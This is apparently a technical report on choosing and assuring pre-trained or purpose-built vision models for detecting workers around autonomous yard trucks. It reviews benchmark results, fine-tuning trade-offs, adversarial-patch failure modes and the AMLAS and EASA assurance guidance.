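An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes, including kinds of object that had no labels in its training data. Grounding DINO (2023) builds on a detector called DINO, which is unrelated to Meta's DINO encoders. It detects objects by matching phrases to parts of the image. The training loss is lower when a candidate box matches the right words, lies close to the labelled box and overlaps more of it.

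A box that overlaps the correct one well can still give a bad distance estimate. Suppose the yard software estimates distance from box height, assuming people are 1.7 metres tall. For the person at 12 metres, a box 124 pixels tall instead of 136 still overlaps the correct box by about 91 percent, so a benchmark would count it as correct. But the software would place the person at about 13.2 metres, an error above the braking contract's 1-metre limit. Even with a perfect box, it would place a worker crouching to a height of 0.85 metres at 24 metres instead of 12.

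The smallest version of Grounding DINO has about 172 million parameters. Newer alternatives include Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, LLMDet and DINO-X, and SAM 3 can do the same job. Carion and colleagues tested DINO-X through its developer's online interface. A truck could not depend on a model it reached online, because the supplier could change the model and the network connection could fail.

The four families also overlap more than they appear to. One version of Perception Encoder learned partly by imitating SAM, and SAM 3 uses Perception Encoder as its backbone. *C-RADIOv4* (Ranzinger, Heinrich et al., 2026) trains encoders of 412 million and 631 million parameters to imitate SigLIP 2, DINOv3 and SAM 3 together. If the camera model used C-RADIOv4 and its monitor used SAM 3, the two might miss the same people despite their different architectures.

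### Adapting a model to the yard

The smallest change is to add a new head to a frozen backbone. The engineers run labelled yard images through the backbone and train only the head to turn the features into detections. Several heads can then share one backbone, which saves computing time. But a head can't recover information that the backbone has discarded, and it may need more than one layer. *PeftCD* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which adapts models to find changes between satellite images, notes that DINOv3 produces features at only one scale, which can blur boundaries. The paper's solution is a head that combines features from several of the backbone's layers.

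Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the backbone can learn distinctions it lacks, such as the difference between a worker in a dark jacket and a shadow. But it requires far more memory and computing time, and training on a few thousand images of the yard may overwrite general features that would have helped in unusual conditions.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) changes the backbone's behaviour with far fewer new numbers. Take one of its weight matrices, *W*₀, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA leaves *W*₀ as it is and learns two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns:

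*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

The rank *r* limits how complex the change to *W*₀ can be, and *α* scales the change. Dong and colleagues use *r* = 8 and *α* = 32. At that rank, adapting a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix means training 16,384 numbers instead of 1,048,576, or 1.6 percent as many. The engineers can add the trained change to *W*₀ before installation, so it need not slow the truck's model.

Dong and colleagues also test adapters, small extra layers inside the network. For features *x*, an adapter calculates *x* + *W*ᵤₚ *f*(*W*down *x*), where *W*down compresses the features, *f* is a simple nonlinear function, and *W*ᵤₚ expands them again. The adapters remain in the finished model and add to its running time. Both methods freeze the original weights but change the backbone's output, so test results for the original backbone do not automatically apply to the adapted one.

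Distillation trains a small student model to imitate a large teacher. Sathyam and Li give a common loss for it:

loss = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for class *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. Softening both probabilities lets the student also learn which wrong classes the teacher gives relatively high probability. Another version minimises the squared difference between the two models' features.

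Distillation matters at the terminal because the camera model must report a person within half a second. If the software requires three detections in a row, a model that takes 200 milliseconds per frame would need 600 milliseconds and miss the deadline, while one that takes 100 milliseconds would leave 200 milliseconds for the camera and the data link. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) describes DINOv3 student models with 29 million to 198 million parameters, designed to run on small devices. The smallest has about 1/230 as many parameters as its teacher.

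Siméoni and colleagues report that their 307-million-parameter student performs close to the teacher across a variety of tasks. That is encouraging, but a student with a similar average score could still miss more crouching workers than the teacher does. A student can also copy the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher classifies a crouching worker as background, the student lowers its training loss by doing the same.

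### From labelling data to controlling the truck

A pre-trained model can be used in several places in the terminal's system. These places differ in how many other things must go wrong before the model's error leads to a collision.

| Role | Option at the terminal | What else must fail before a truck hits someone |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling and searching data | SAM 3.1 outlines people in recorded footage | The camera model, the tests that approved it, and the scanner |
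| Generating tests | An image generator produces rare yard scenes | The camera model, the remaining tests, and the scanner |
| Monitoring another model | An image-text model checks for fog or a dirty lens | The camera model and the scanner |
| Backbone of the main model | A small DINOv3 model with a head trained on yard images | The head, which can rarely correct the error, and the scanner |
| Main model, zero-shot | SAM 3.1 with the prompt "person" | The scanner |

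**Labelling and searching data.** Using a pre-trained model to label and search data looks like the safest role because the model never runs on the truck, but errors in its labels can make both the camera model and its tests wrong if they rely on the same labels.

Suppose the operator records 10,000 encounters and SAM 3.1 labels them, but it misses the person in 200, all of them crouching or half hidden. The engineers train the camera model on half the recordings and test it on the other half, with 100 of the unlabelled people in each. The camera model learns to treat such people as background. In the test half, it misses all 100 of them and 3 of the 4,900 labelled people. The engineers can count only the 3 labelled misses, so they measure a miss rate of about 1 in 1,600 and approve the model. The true rate is 103 in 5,000, or about 1 in 49. With 400 encounters a day, the camera would miss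 about eight people.

If the camera model found some of the 100, the test would record these correct detections as false alarms, and the engineers might raise the detection threshold to get rid of them.

The process used to build SAM 3's training data shows how developers can limit such errors. A model proposes outlines, which are checked first for quality and then for whether every matching object has one. Human annotators correct the examples that fail the second check. Carion and colleagues later used the human decisions to train AI models that perform both checks, which roughly doubled the speed of the work.

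They also measured how much the checks help. They withheld food and drink images from the training of SAM 3 and the checking models, then trained SAM 3 further on that subject with different kinds of labels. Unchecked automatic labels helped somewhat but worked much less well than labels made by humans and AI together. Automatic labels checked by the AI models eventually worked almost as well as the human-checked ones.

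That supports automatic labelling with checks, at least for average accuracy on food and drink. The terminal has more reason to worry about people the model doesn't outline. In new subject areas, the model that checked outline quality worked well without further training, but the model that looked for missing objects needed some more human supervision. For the yard, people should therefore label part of the test footage from scratch and choose that part without the model's help, perhaps by using the laser scanner's records to find moments when something entered a truck's path.

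A single quality score for automatic labels doesn't reveal such gaps. NVIDIA reports that its Alpamayo 2 Super model's written driving explanations scored 0.652 for similarity to experts' annotations on 8,000 of the company's own clips. That score could be lower because an explanation uses different words from the experts' or because it omits a pedestrian, but only the omission would make the label dangerous.

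Searching has a similar weakness. If an engineer uses an image-text model to search the footage for "crouching worker", the results will contain only the workers the model matches to that phrase. The engineer may then conclude that the yard has few crouching workers, or that the test set contains enough.

**Generating tests.** *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes using image generators to produce varied test scenes from written requirements. It also proposes measuring coverage with an image-text model, counting an image as covering "night" or "rain" if its similarity to that word exceeds a threshold. Both proposals are research ideas without measured results.

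An error here affects the yard by causing a mistaken approval. If the generator draws a standing worker when the prompt asks for a crouching one, and the image-text model still labels the image "crouching", the engineers will record a hazard as tested when it was not. A person inspecting a sample of the images would catch many such errors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend treating these models as assistants and checking their outputs independently wherever engineers can specify what is correct.

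A pre-trained vision model can monitor another model. Mavridou and colleagues illustrate this with a NASA rover that must follow a path to a traffic cone. CLIP compares each camera image with captions for "on the path" and "at the cone", and a caption counts as true if its similarity to the image is above 0.4. A simple state machine then checks whether these events occur in the required order.

At the terminal, a monitor that wrongly reports clear conditions does no harm while the camera model works. It becomes dangerous when fog hides a worker and the truck drives on because the monitor missed the fog. The monitor could also contribute to accidents if the operator allowed higher speeds because of it. False alarms are also a risk, since staff may start to ignore or disable a monitor that keeps stopping trucks.

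**Backbone of the main model.** A pre-trained model used as the backbone affects every detection, so a weakness in its features could hide a worker from the planner. Testing on yard images can reveal the problem if the images include the affected workers and are labeled correctly.

The connection to the planner can make matters worse by hiding uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues recommend that, along with a label such as "pedestrian", the perception component report the evidence and uncertainty, where and for how long the result applies, and the conditions in which the component is expected to be reliable. It should also be able to report "unknown", so that a truck could slow down for an object that the head cannot classify instead of treating it as empty space.

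**Main model, zero-shot.** If SAM 3.1 filled this role, its output would reach the planner without any training on yard images to correct errors inherited from pre-training. Such models can perform poorly on specialised subjects. On a collection of datasets that included such subjects, fine-tuning SAM 3 with ten examples raised its average precision from 15.2 to 36.5.

The prompt would also become part of the safety design. "Person" and "worker" might select different people, so changing the wording would require new tests. SAM 3 accepts only simple noun phrases, and Carion and colleagues acknowledge that even these can be ambiguous. The second terminal's rule about drivers in parked, open-sided vehicles would not fit in one, so the engineers would have to implement it in other software.

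The operator can combine these roles, and if it builds its own camera model, it can still use a pre-trained model in any of the offline roles. A detector trained entirely by the operator would still inherit SAM 3.1's mistakes if SAM 3.1 had labelled the operator's footage. If the operator also used SAM 3.1 to monitor that detector, the workers SAM 3.1 tends to miss would be absent from both the training and test labels, and the monitor would raise no alarm when a truck approached them.

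## How pre-trained and purpose-built models compare in tests

To compare fairly how many people each kind of camera model misses, the operator's engineers would have to train a purpose-built model and adapt a pre-trained one on the same yard images, then test both on the same encounters. Published comparisons are rarely this controlled. Often the pre-trained model is many times larger, or only one of the two has trained on images like those in the test. The results also depend heavily on what the test changes. Pre-trained backbones tend to do well when the appearance of a familiar scene changes, while zero-shot detectors can fail almost completely on unfamiliar objects.

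### Familiar scenes that look different

*The Constant Eye* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well driving software performs when only the appearance of the scene changes. The study used an image generator to redraw the camera images from 2,304 scenarios in NAVSIM, a dataset of real city driving, in ten styles, including heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and vintage photograph. The road and the vehicles stayed in almost exactly the same places, so any loss of performance should come from the change in appearance.

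The test covered three planners, programs that turn camera images into a path for the car. LTF predicts one path, DiffusionDrive refines rough paths in several steps, and GTRS-Dense scores a large set of candidate paths and takes the best. Each planner came in three versions:

- a conventional backbone that had trained for the driving task on ordinary images
- the same backbone with extra training on five of the ten styles
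- a frozen DINOv3 backbone, with an adapter and planning head that had trained only on ordinary images

The test used the other five styles, which none of the versions had trained on. The score, out of 100, multiplies penalties, such as those for causing a collision or leaving the road, by a weighted average of ratings for qualities like progress and comfort. Each cell below gives the score on the original images, then the score in the new styles.

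| Planner | Conventional backbone | With extra styles in training | Frozen DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

On the original images, the three versions of each planner scored within 1.2 points of one another, so a test in ordinary conditions would hardly have separated them. In the new styles, the planners with DINOv3 lost less than a point, while the conventional ones lost between 5 and 8.5. Training the conventional planners on other styles closed between a quarter and two-thirds of the gap. On a harder, partly simulated driving test, the frozen DINOv3 backbone beat the conventional one by 5.2, 6.0 and 1.3 points, but it clearly beat the version trained on extra styles only in DiffusionDrive.

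The same pattern appeared in three different planners, which is good evidence for the frozen backbone, but redrawn images are milder than real bad weather. Because the generator keeps every object in place, its images can't show a pedestrian hidden by spray. A real change of site, such as moving a scanner model to another hospital, also changes more than appearance. Model size may explain part of the advantage, since LTF lost 2.2 percent of its score with a smaller DINOv3 model and 1.0 percent with the larger one.

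*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday image change, such as JPEG compression and adjustments to brightness and contrast. The models' features changed enough for the researchers to call the models generally non-robust, and classifiers that relied on those features became less accurate. This is compatible with the driving result, since one backbone can be more robust than another and still be non-robust. If the yard cameras compress their images, the engineers should test with the same compression.

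### Unfamiliar objects

Zero-shot detectors do well on cars, trucks and pedestrians, which are common in web images. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 datasets of less common things, with 564 classes and 164,149 images from fields such as medicine, industry and aerial photography. Without further training, Grounding DINO had a mean average precision of 49.2 on an older collection from the same website but only 16 on the new one. On the hardest medical datasets it scored below 2 percent.

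Part of the difficulty comes from the class names, since a name like "DIP" or "block" may mean little to a model that matches phrases to images. Explaining the names did not reliably help. When Robicheaux and colleagues gave general multimodal models written instructions for each class, Qwen2.5-VL improved but Gemini 2.5 Pro became considerably worse.

Fine-tuning helped much more. With about ten labelled examples of each class, a fine-tuned Grounding DINO beat every version of YOLO, a family of small, fast detectors, by more than 10 percent. Pre-training was therefore a valuable starting point, even on subjects where the model was almost useless without fine-tuning.

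*Towards benchmarking Western Bluebird detection in the wild* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Before any training on the birds, the open-vocabulary detector YOLO-World had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.008. Nine in ten of its detections were correct, but it found fewer than 1 bird in 100. An engineer who reviewed only the detections would have thought it was working well. Fine-tuning raised its recall to 0.897 and its precision to 0.981, the best balance of the two among the models tested. Faster R-CNN, an older supervised detector, still placed its boxes more accurately.

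The confidence threshold probably caused much of that initial failure. YOLO-World's average precision before fine-tuning was 0.454 when boxes only had to overlap the correct ones by half. Average precision can't exceed a detector's highest recall at any threshold, so at a lower threshold the model must have found at least 45 percent of the birds. Choosing that threshold takes labelled images, so even a zero-shot detector needs data from the place where it will work.

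Small models trained on a task can beat much larger ones that were not. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) compared SAM 3, used zero-shot, with fine-tuned YOLO11 models on an object-outlining task, using F1, which combines precision and recall. SAM 3 scored 59.8 percent. The medium-sized YOLO11 scored 72.2 percent with about 1/29 as many parameters and 1/20 of the delay, and the smallest, with 2.5 million parameters, scored 68.9 percent. This comparison mainly measures the value of training on the task, because SAM 3 received none. Carion and colleagues found that ten examples can more than double SAM 3's average precision on specialised subjects.

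An object's size in the image also matters. *When Does Supervised Training Pay Off?* (2025) compared YOLOv8m with two general multimodal models on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes.

| Object size | YOLOv8m | Gemini Flash 2.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 96 pixels | 96.2% | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| 32 to 96 pixels | 92.8% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Under 32 pixels | 76.3% | 41.8% | 44.2% |

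YOLOv8m was trained for the specific task, so the size of its lead is weak evidence of how the models would compare at a new site. Its lead grew as objects got smaller, which is more informative. The paper attributes this to image encoders that work in patches, where a tiny object fills less than one patch. If the yard images were shrunk to 640 pixels wide, a half-hidden person 12 metres away would fall into the smallest size group.

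### Preventing collisions in simulation

Detection scores don't show whether a machine will avoid a collision. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, measured this more directly. A safety filter watches another controller and takes over when a planned action looks dangerous. It estimates a value *V* for each state *s* of the system:

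*V*(*s*) = min{ *h*(*s*), maxₐ *V*(next state after action *a*) }

Here *h*(*s*) is negative if the system is already in a failure state, such as a collision. *V*(*s*) is the worst safety margin the system will have from now on if it always takes the best action, so a negative *V*(*s*) means failure is unavoidable. The filter has to estimate *V* from camera images, sometimes with readings of the machine's own motion, so the estimate depends on the backbone.

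The researchers built filters on five kinds of pre-trained features, two of them from DINOv2. They trained each filter once with the backbone frozen and once with fine-tuning, and also trained a vision network from scratch. In the simulated tasks, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, a car seen from above had to steer past two obstacles, and a vehicle had to drive to a goal among hazards using its own camera. Each filter ran for 50 episodes per task. The table gives the average number of moments per episode in a failure state. The pre-trained rows are averages over all five kinds of features.

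| Filter's backbone | Humanoid | Car from above | Drive to goal | Goals reached in that drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.1 | 100% |
| Pre-trained, frozen | 3.37 | 8.18 | 57.6 | 46% |
| Trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.0 | 28% |
| Pre-trained, fine-tuned | 2.50 | 4.77 | 30.8 | 26% |

On average, a filter with a frozen backbone did little or no better than no filter in two of the three tasks, and worse than one trained from scratch in all three. Fine-tuning reduced violations in 14 of 15 combinations of features and task. But on the drive to the goal, some of the improvement came from the vehicle reaching its goal less often. It did so in only about a quarter of episodes with a fine-tuned filter, compared with every episode without one. The car seen from above averaged 0.6 violations with the best fine-tuned backbone and still reached its goal 98 percent of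 the time.

This result differs from that of the driving study, in which frozen features did best, because Tabbara and colleagues trained and tested their filters in the same simulated environments. The backbone did not have to handle a change in appearance, so the filter benefited from features suited to the task. The better choice therefore depends partly on whether an operator expects new lighting or will keep the robot in the same room.

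Better perception did not always make the machine safer either. For the drive to the goal, the researchers also trained classifiers to recognise failure states. The classifier's output correlated with the true safety margin at 0.93 when it used fine-tuned DINOv2 patch features and at 0.79 when it used the VC-1 backbone. Yet the filter with DINOv2 features averaged 35.8 violations, compared with 19.4 for the one with VC-1, although both reached the goal almost equally often.

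### Whether the test conditions were really new

RoboDistill, which finds vehicles by combining camera images with lidar (laser-scanner) data, has some of the largest reported gains in robustness. Song, Liu and colleagues built it around the first Segment Anything Model and tested it on KITTI-C, a driving dataset with artificial weather and sensor faults (*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, 2026). The table shows average precision for cars.

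| System | Snow | Rain | Fog | Sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional camera-lidar detector | 34.8 | 41.3 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| With SAM, frozen | 45.2 | 47.8 | 63.2 | 79.2 |
| With SAM, fine-tuned | 58.0 | 56.8 | 69.3 | 83.2 |
| Full RoboDistill | 85.5 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |

The largest improvement in rain and snow comes from an extra round of pre-training. Song and colleagues took driving images, added every type of corruption in the benchmark, hid parts of each image and trained the encoder to reconstruct the clean original. When they used the original SAM instead of this retrained encoder, the score in rain fell from 86.8 to 56.8. They report no version of the conventional detector with this extra training. The result is good evidence that training on a known kind of corruption works, but weak evidence about conditions that nobody anticipated.

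RoboDistill is also slow. On an A100, a data-centre processor, adding the new parts cut the speed from 10.8 frames per second to 3.0, which would give a yard truck at most two frames in its half-second. A version with a much smaller encoder ran at 5.8 frames per second and lost less than a point in snow. Much of the robustness comes from the lidar. On a second dataset with artificial snow, the camera branch alone scored 51.0, the lidar branch alone 65.0 and both together 69.0.

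Song and colleagues deliberately exposed their model to the test conditions, but web-scale pre-training can do the same by accident. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) cited CLIP's accuracy on sketches, 35 percent higher than that of models trained on ImageNet, as a sign of robustness. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, whereas CLIP had learned from images across the web, where sketches are common.

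In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and Rusak (2023) tested whether near-copies of the test images in the training data explained CLIP's performance. They removed the images most similar to the test images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near-copies were not enough to explain CLIP's performance.

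In a follow-up to that test, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted LAION by style and found that at least 6.4 percent of the cleaned collection, or 12 million images, still consisted of sketches, paintings and similar pictures. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs only, it did noticeably worse on sketches and paintings. They concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalising to new kinds of image.

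The same explanation may apply to the driving study. The Instagram posts behind DINOv3 probably include plenty of snow, sunsets and vintage filters, so the redrawn styles, though new to the planners, may not have been new to the backbone. The backbone is still useful in snow, but it is risky to assume that a model which copes with snow will also cope with something rare on Instagram, such as a worker in reflective clothing under yard lamps. The operator can keep its test footage out of its own training, but it can't search the supplier's images for such scenes.

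More recent work supports a middle position. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) confirmed that training on more types of image helps a model handle new types. But adding a type to the training data did not always help the model recognise objects in that type that it had only seen in other types. A model that has seen cars in fog and workers in sunshine may therefore still fail to recognise workers in fog.

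Distortions designed to challenge web-trained models provide another test of the explanation. In *LAION-C* (2025), these models lost accuracy more sharply than on ImageNet-C, an older benchmark. Fine-tuning a large model on the same distortions restored much of the accuracy. *LAION-C* used this result only to show that the distorted images were still recognisable, and cautioned against treating such fine-tuning as a way to make models robust in general, a caution that also applies to RoboDistill's scores.

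### Robustness lost through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can improve a model on the yard's images while making it worse elsewhere. A simplified model shows how. Suppose the backbone is a matrix *B* that turns an image *x* into features *Bx*, and the head is a list of weights *v*, so the output is *v*ᵀ*Bx*. For a training image with correct answer *y*, fine-tuning reduces the error ½(*v*ᵀ*Bx* − *y*)² by changing the backbone a little at a time, with step size *η*:

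change in *B* = −*η* (*v*ᵀ*Bx* − *y*) *v* *x*ᵀ

The features of another image *z* then change in proportion to *x*ᵀ*z*, which measures how much the two images have in common. If this is zero for every training image, the features of *z* do not change. But the head changes during the same training to fit the new features of the yard images, so its output may be wrong when it receives the old features of *z*. With a frozen backbone, both kinds of image keep their pre-trained features. Real networks are more complicated, but the same kind of mismatch can develop.

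Kumar and colleagues described this mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Across ten datasets, they compared full fine-tuning with training only a head on a frozen backbone. Full fine-tuning was 2 percent more accurate on images like those in training and 7 percent less accurate on images that differed from them.

The driving study repeated this comparison with a newer backbone, DINOv3. On the standard test, LTF scored 86.8 with the backbone fine-tuned and 86.4 with it frozen. In the new styles, it scored 79.9 with the backbone fine-tuned and 84.5 with it frozen. Fine-tuning therefore raised the score by 0.4 points on the standard test but lowered it by 4.6 in the new styles, so choosing by the standard test alone would have favored the less robust version.

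Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. In the RoboDistill experiments, fine-tuned SAM beat frozen SAM in all four kinds of weather. It also did better on clean images, which suggests that SAM's original features were a poor fit for locating cars in three dimensions. Liu and colleagues propose a form of fine-tuning designed to produce stable features, and report that it improves robustness without making the features less useful. The outcome seems to depend on how well the frozen features suit the task and on what the fine-tuning optimizes for. The yard's engineers could train both versions and compare them on footage from conditions that neither was trained on.

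### Missed people and misplaced people

Two models with the same failure rate can cause different problems for a truck. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) studied how eleven models fail when a person wears a patch designed to hide them from the model being tested. The models were three conventional detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors and five small vision-language models, which answer a written request with the coordinates of a bounding box.

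The researchers tested each model on 331 ordinary images and on 999 street scenes from Waymo's public driving dataset. They counted a failure only if the model could locate the same person behind a plain grey patch. A model that failed reported no box (an omission), a wrong box on the patch (a substitution) or a wrong box somewhere else (a displacement). The table gives each result as a percentage of the images the model handled correctly with the grey patch.

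| Model | Ordinary images: no box | Ordinary images: wrong box | Waymo: no box | Waymo: wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 62.2 | 3.1 | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 53.5 | 8.4 | 61.2 | 19.2 |
| YOLO-World | 15.6 | 2.5 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 29.9 | 25.0 | 1.4 | 38.9 |
| InternVL3-2B | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
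| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 39.7 |

The first three models, all conventional detectors, failed mainly by omission on both sets. InternVL3-2B and both versions of Grounding DINO mostly missed the person in ordinary images, but on Waymo they usually put a box in the wrong place. Qwen3-VL-2B always reported a box. YOLO-World also takes text prompts but failed like the conventional detectors, so accepting text does not alone determine how a model fails.

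Liang and colleagues argue that a downstream system can detect an omission but may be unable to tell a wrong box from a correct one. At the terminal, the truck can detect an omission only if other data, such as a laser-scanner reading or a detection in the previous frame, suggest that a person is present. Otherwise it can't distinguish a missed worker from an empty lane. A wrong box is dangerous because it can pass such a check. The camera and the scanner would both report an object, but the camera would give the wrong position.

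The researchers added the patches only digitally and had full access to each model, so the percentages don't show how often a real attack would succeed. Failures without an attack might also split differently between missed objects and wrong boxes.

Without any patch, the larger version of Grounding DINO located 90.7 percent of the Waymo pedestrians and Qwen3-VL-2B located 90.3 percent, while the three conventional detectors located between 65.8 and 75.5 percent. For an object as common as a pedestrian, broad pre-training can beat a small conventional detector, although the conventional detectors ran with a higher confidence threshold, which lowers recall. InternVL3-2B, however, located only 27.6 percent. With the patch unchanged, rephrasing the prompt raised the failure rate of one vision-language model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, from 9.2 percent to as much as 42.7 percent.

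### Which results apply to which task

The choice between these models depends on the job, and each piece of support has a weakness.

| Task | Option with the best support | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects in new lighting or weather | Frozen pre-trained backbone with a trained head | One driving study with redrawn images |
| Unusual objects with few labelled examples | Fine-tuned open-vocabulary detector | Average scores, which can hide poor results on one class |
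| One fixed task with ample labels and little computing power | Small detector trained on the task | The larger rivals had no training on the task |
| Collision avoidance in an unchanging setting | Fine-tuned pre-trained backbone | Simulation only, and some filters often prevented the task |
| Known types of sensor corruption | Training on those corruptions | No test on unexpected corruptions |

The terminal's camera model belongs partly in the first row, because people are familiar objects and the second terminal has dimmer lamps. It also belongs in the second row if crouching workers behind containers are rare in the pre-training data. The engineers would have good reason to try a frozen backbone first, then test whether fine-tuning helps the model detect more of the difficult cases without making it miss easy ones in bad light.

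These results can help the engineers choose candidates, but they are far from establishing a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters. Even the 999 Waymo images are too few. A model that missed 3 people in every 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of finding everyone in a set that size, and the set might contain nobody crouching in fog. The detection scores also cover single images rather than whole encounters.

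Safety also depends on how the system reacts over time. In the main driving comparison, Wang and colleagues scored a planned path for each recorded scene, and the car's choices did not affect later images. Tabbara and colleagues let the controller's actions affect later images, but only in simulation.

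## What must be proved for each route, and to whom

Even if a camera model misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 in the operator's own tests, someone outside the team still has to accept the result. Depending on the product, that may be a customer, an independent assessor or a regulator, and they will ask where the model came from as well as how it scored. Only an operator that trained the model itself will have full records of how it was made.

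### The stages of the argument

A safety argument for a learned component has to cover its whole development. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, divides the work into six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet, given its surroundings and the other safeguards.
2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable requirements for the model.
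3. Data: they specify what the data must contain, then collect and check it.
4. Learning: they train candidate models, compare them and choose one.
5. Verification: they test the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen.
6. Deployment: they install the model in the system and test the integrated result.

Each stage ends with a written part of the safety case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence. Engineers can also return to an earlier stage. For example, if the model fails more often on images taken in bright sunlight than on others, they may have to go back to the data stage and collect more of them.

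The requirements stage turns a requirement about the world into one about the model's output. In AMLAS's example, a car must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. This becomes a requirement that the model's boxes be no more than 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. If the terminal's software estimated distance from box height, a box 10 percent too tall would make a person 12 metres away appear to be 10.9 metres away, which is an error on the safe side.

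The data stage has four kinds of requirement, including relevance and completeness. Relevance means that the data resemble the place of use, for instance because the cameras were mounted at the same height as they will be on the vehicle. Completeness means that the data cover how conditions vary. AMLAS gives the example of a sign detector with 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion, which produce 16,856 combinations. Few projects can collect data for every combination, but the engineers can list the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. At the terminal, four postures, three kinds of lighting, three kinds of weather and four degrees of occlusion would give 144 combinations.

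Accuracy mostly concerns the labels. In a study of retinal images that AMLAS cites, the same model made 30 percent fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by discussion instead of by majority vote. Balance concerns how often each kind of example appears. To predict acute kidney failure, DeepMind trained a model on records that were 93.6 percent male, although hospitals would use the model for women too.

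Engineers keep one log of how they collected, labelled and supplemented the data, and another of how they chose and trained the model. They also keep separate data sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They hide what they find from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to pass those cases without fixing the general weakness.

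### Where an adopter's evidence runs out

Test results directly support the claim that a model meets its requirements, but AMLAS also calls for assurance about how the model's developers managed the data and training, as engineers provide for conventional software. Tests cover only some of the scenes a truck will meet, so development records help a reviewer judge whether the model is likely to behave similarly in the rest.

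| Stage | Builder | Adopter of a pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping and requirements | Can produce all the evidence | Can produce all the evidence |
| Data | Can produce all the evidence | Has records only for its own training and test images |
| Learning | Can produce all the evidence | Has records only for training it carried out itself |
| Verification | Can test on data hidden from the developers | Can do the same, but may be unable to rule out that the supplier trained on public test images |
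| Deployment | Can produce all the evidence | Can produce all the evidence |

The verification gap is the easiest to close, because footage that the operator records after the supplier releases the model cannot have been in its pre-training data.

The gaps in the evidence about data and learning depend on what the model's developer released. AMLAS lets engineers reuse an existing dataset if they explain why it suits the new setting. Its example is JAAD, a public collection of pedestrian footage with extensive labels but a limited range of road crossings. Engineers would have to justify that limited range, which they can do because they can inspect the footage. An operator that adopted KE:SAI's driving model could make a similar argument from its public data, full training recipe and log of experiments. Most of Alpamayo 1's training data is private, so an operator would have little to examine.

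If SAM 3.1 labels the yard footage, even a builder has to explain in the data log why those labels are accurate. The builder knows as little about SAM 3.1's training as any other user.

### Aviation's objectives for each route

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) details this division of work in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper is guidance for companies preparing for approval, not yet a binding rule. It covers systems that assist people or act under their oversight, so it would not cover a driverless truck, but its treatment of reused models applies well beyond aircraft.

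EASA discusses the use-as-is route, which covers off-the-shelf models, including open-source ones, separately from the adapt route, or transfer learning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a new task. Some off-the-shelf models still need conversion to run on the target computer, while others come as a finished package that the supplier has already verified on that computer.

| EASA objectives | Subject | Build | Adapt | Use as is |
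|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU-02, RU-03 | Suitability and unused functions of the existing model | Not needed | Apply to the starting model | Apply |
| DM-01 to DM-07 | Collecting, preparing, dividing and checking data | Apply | Apply, with a possible exemption for DM-05 | Apply to test data only; DM-06 drops out |
| LM-01 | Description of the model's architecture | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| LM-02 | Requirements for the training process | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
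| LM-03 to LM-08, LM-11 | Training tools, records, repeatability and stability | Apply | Apply | Supplier's documents may suffice; otherwise apply |
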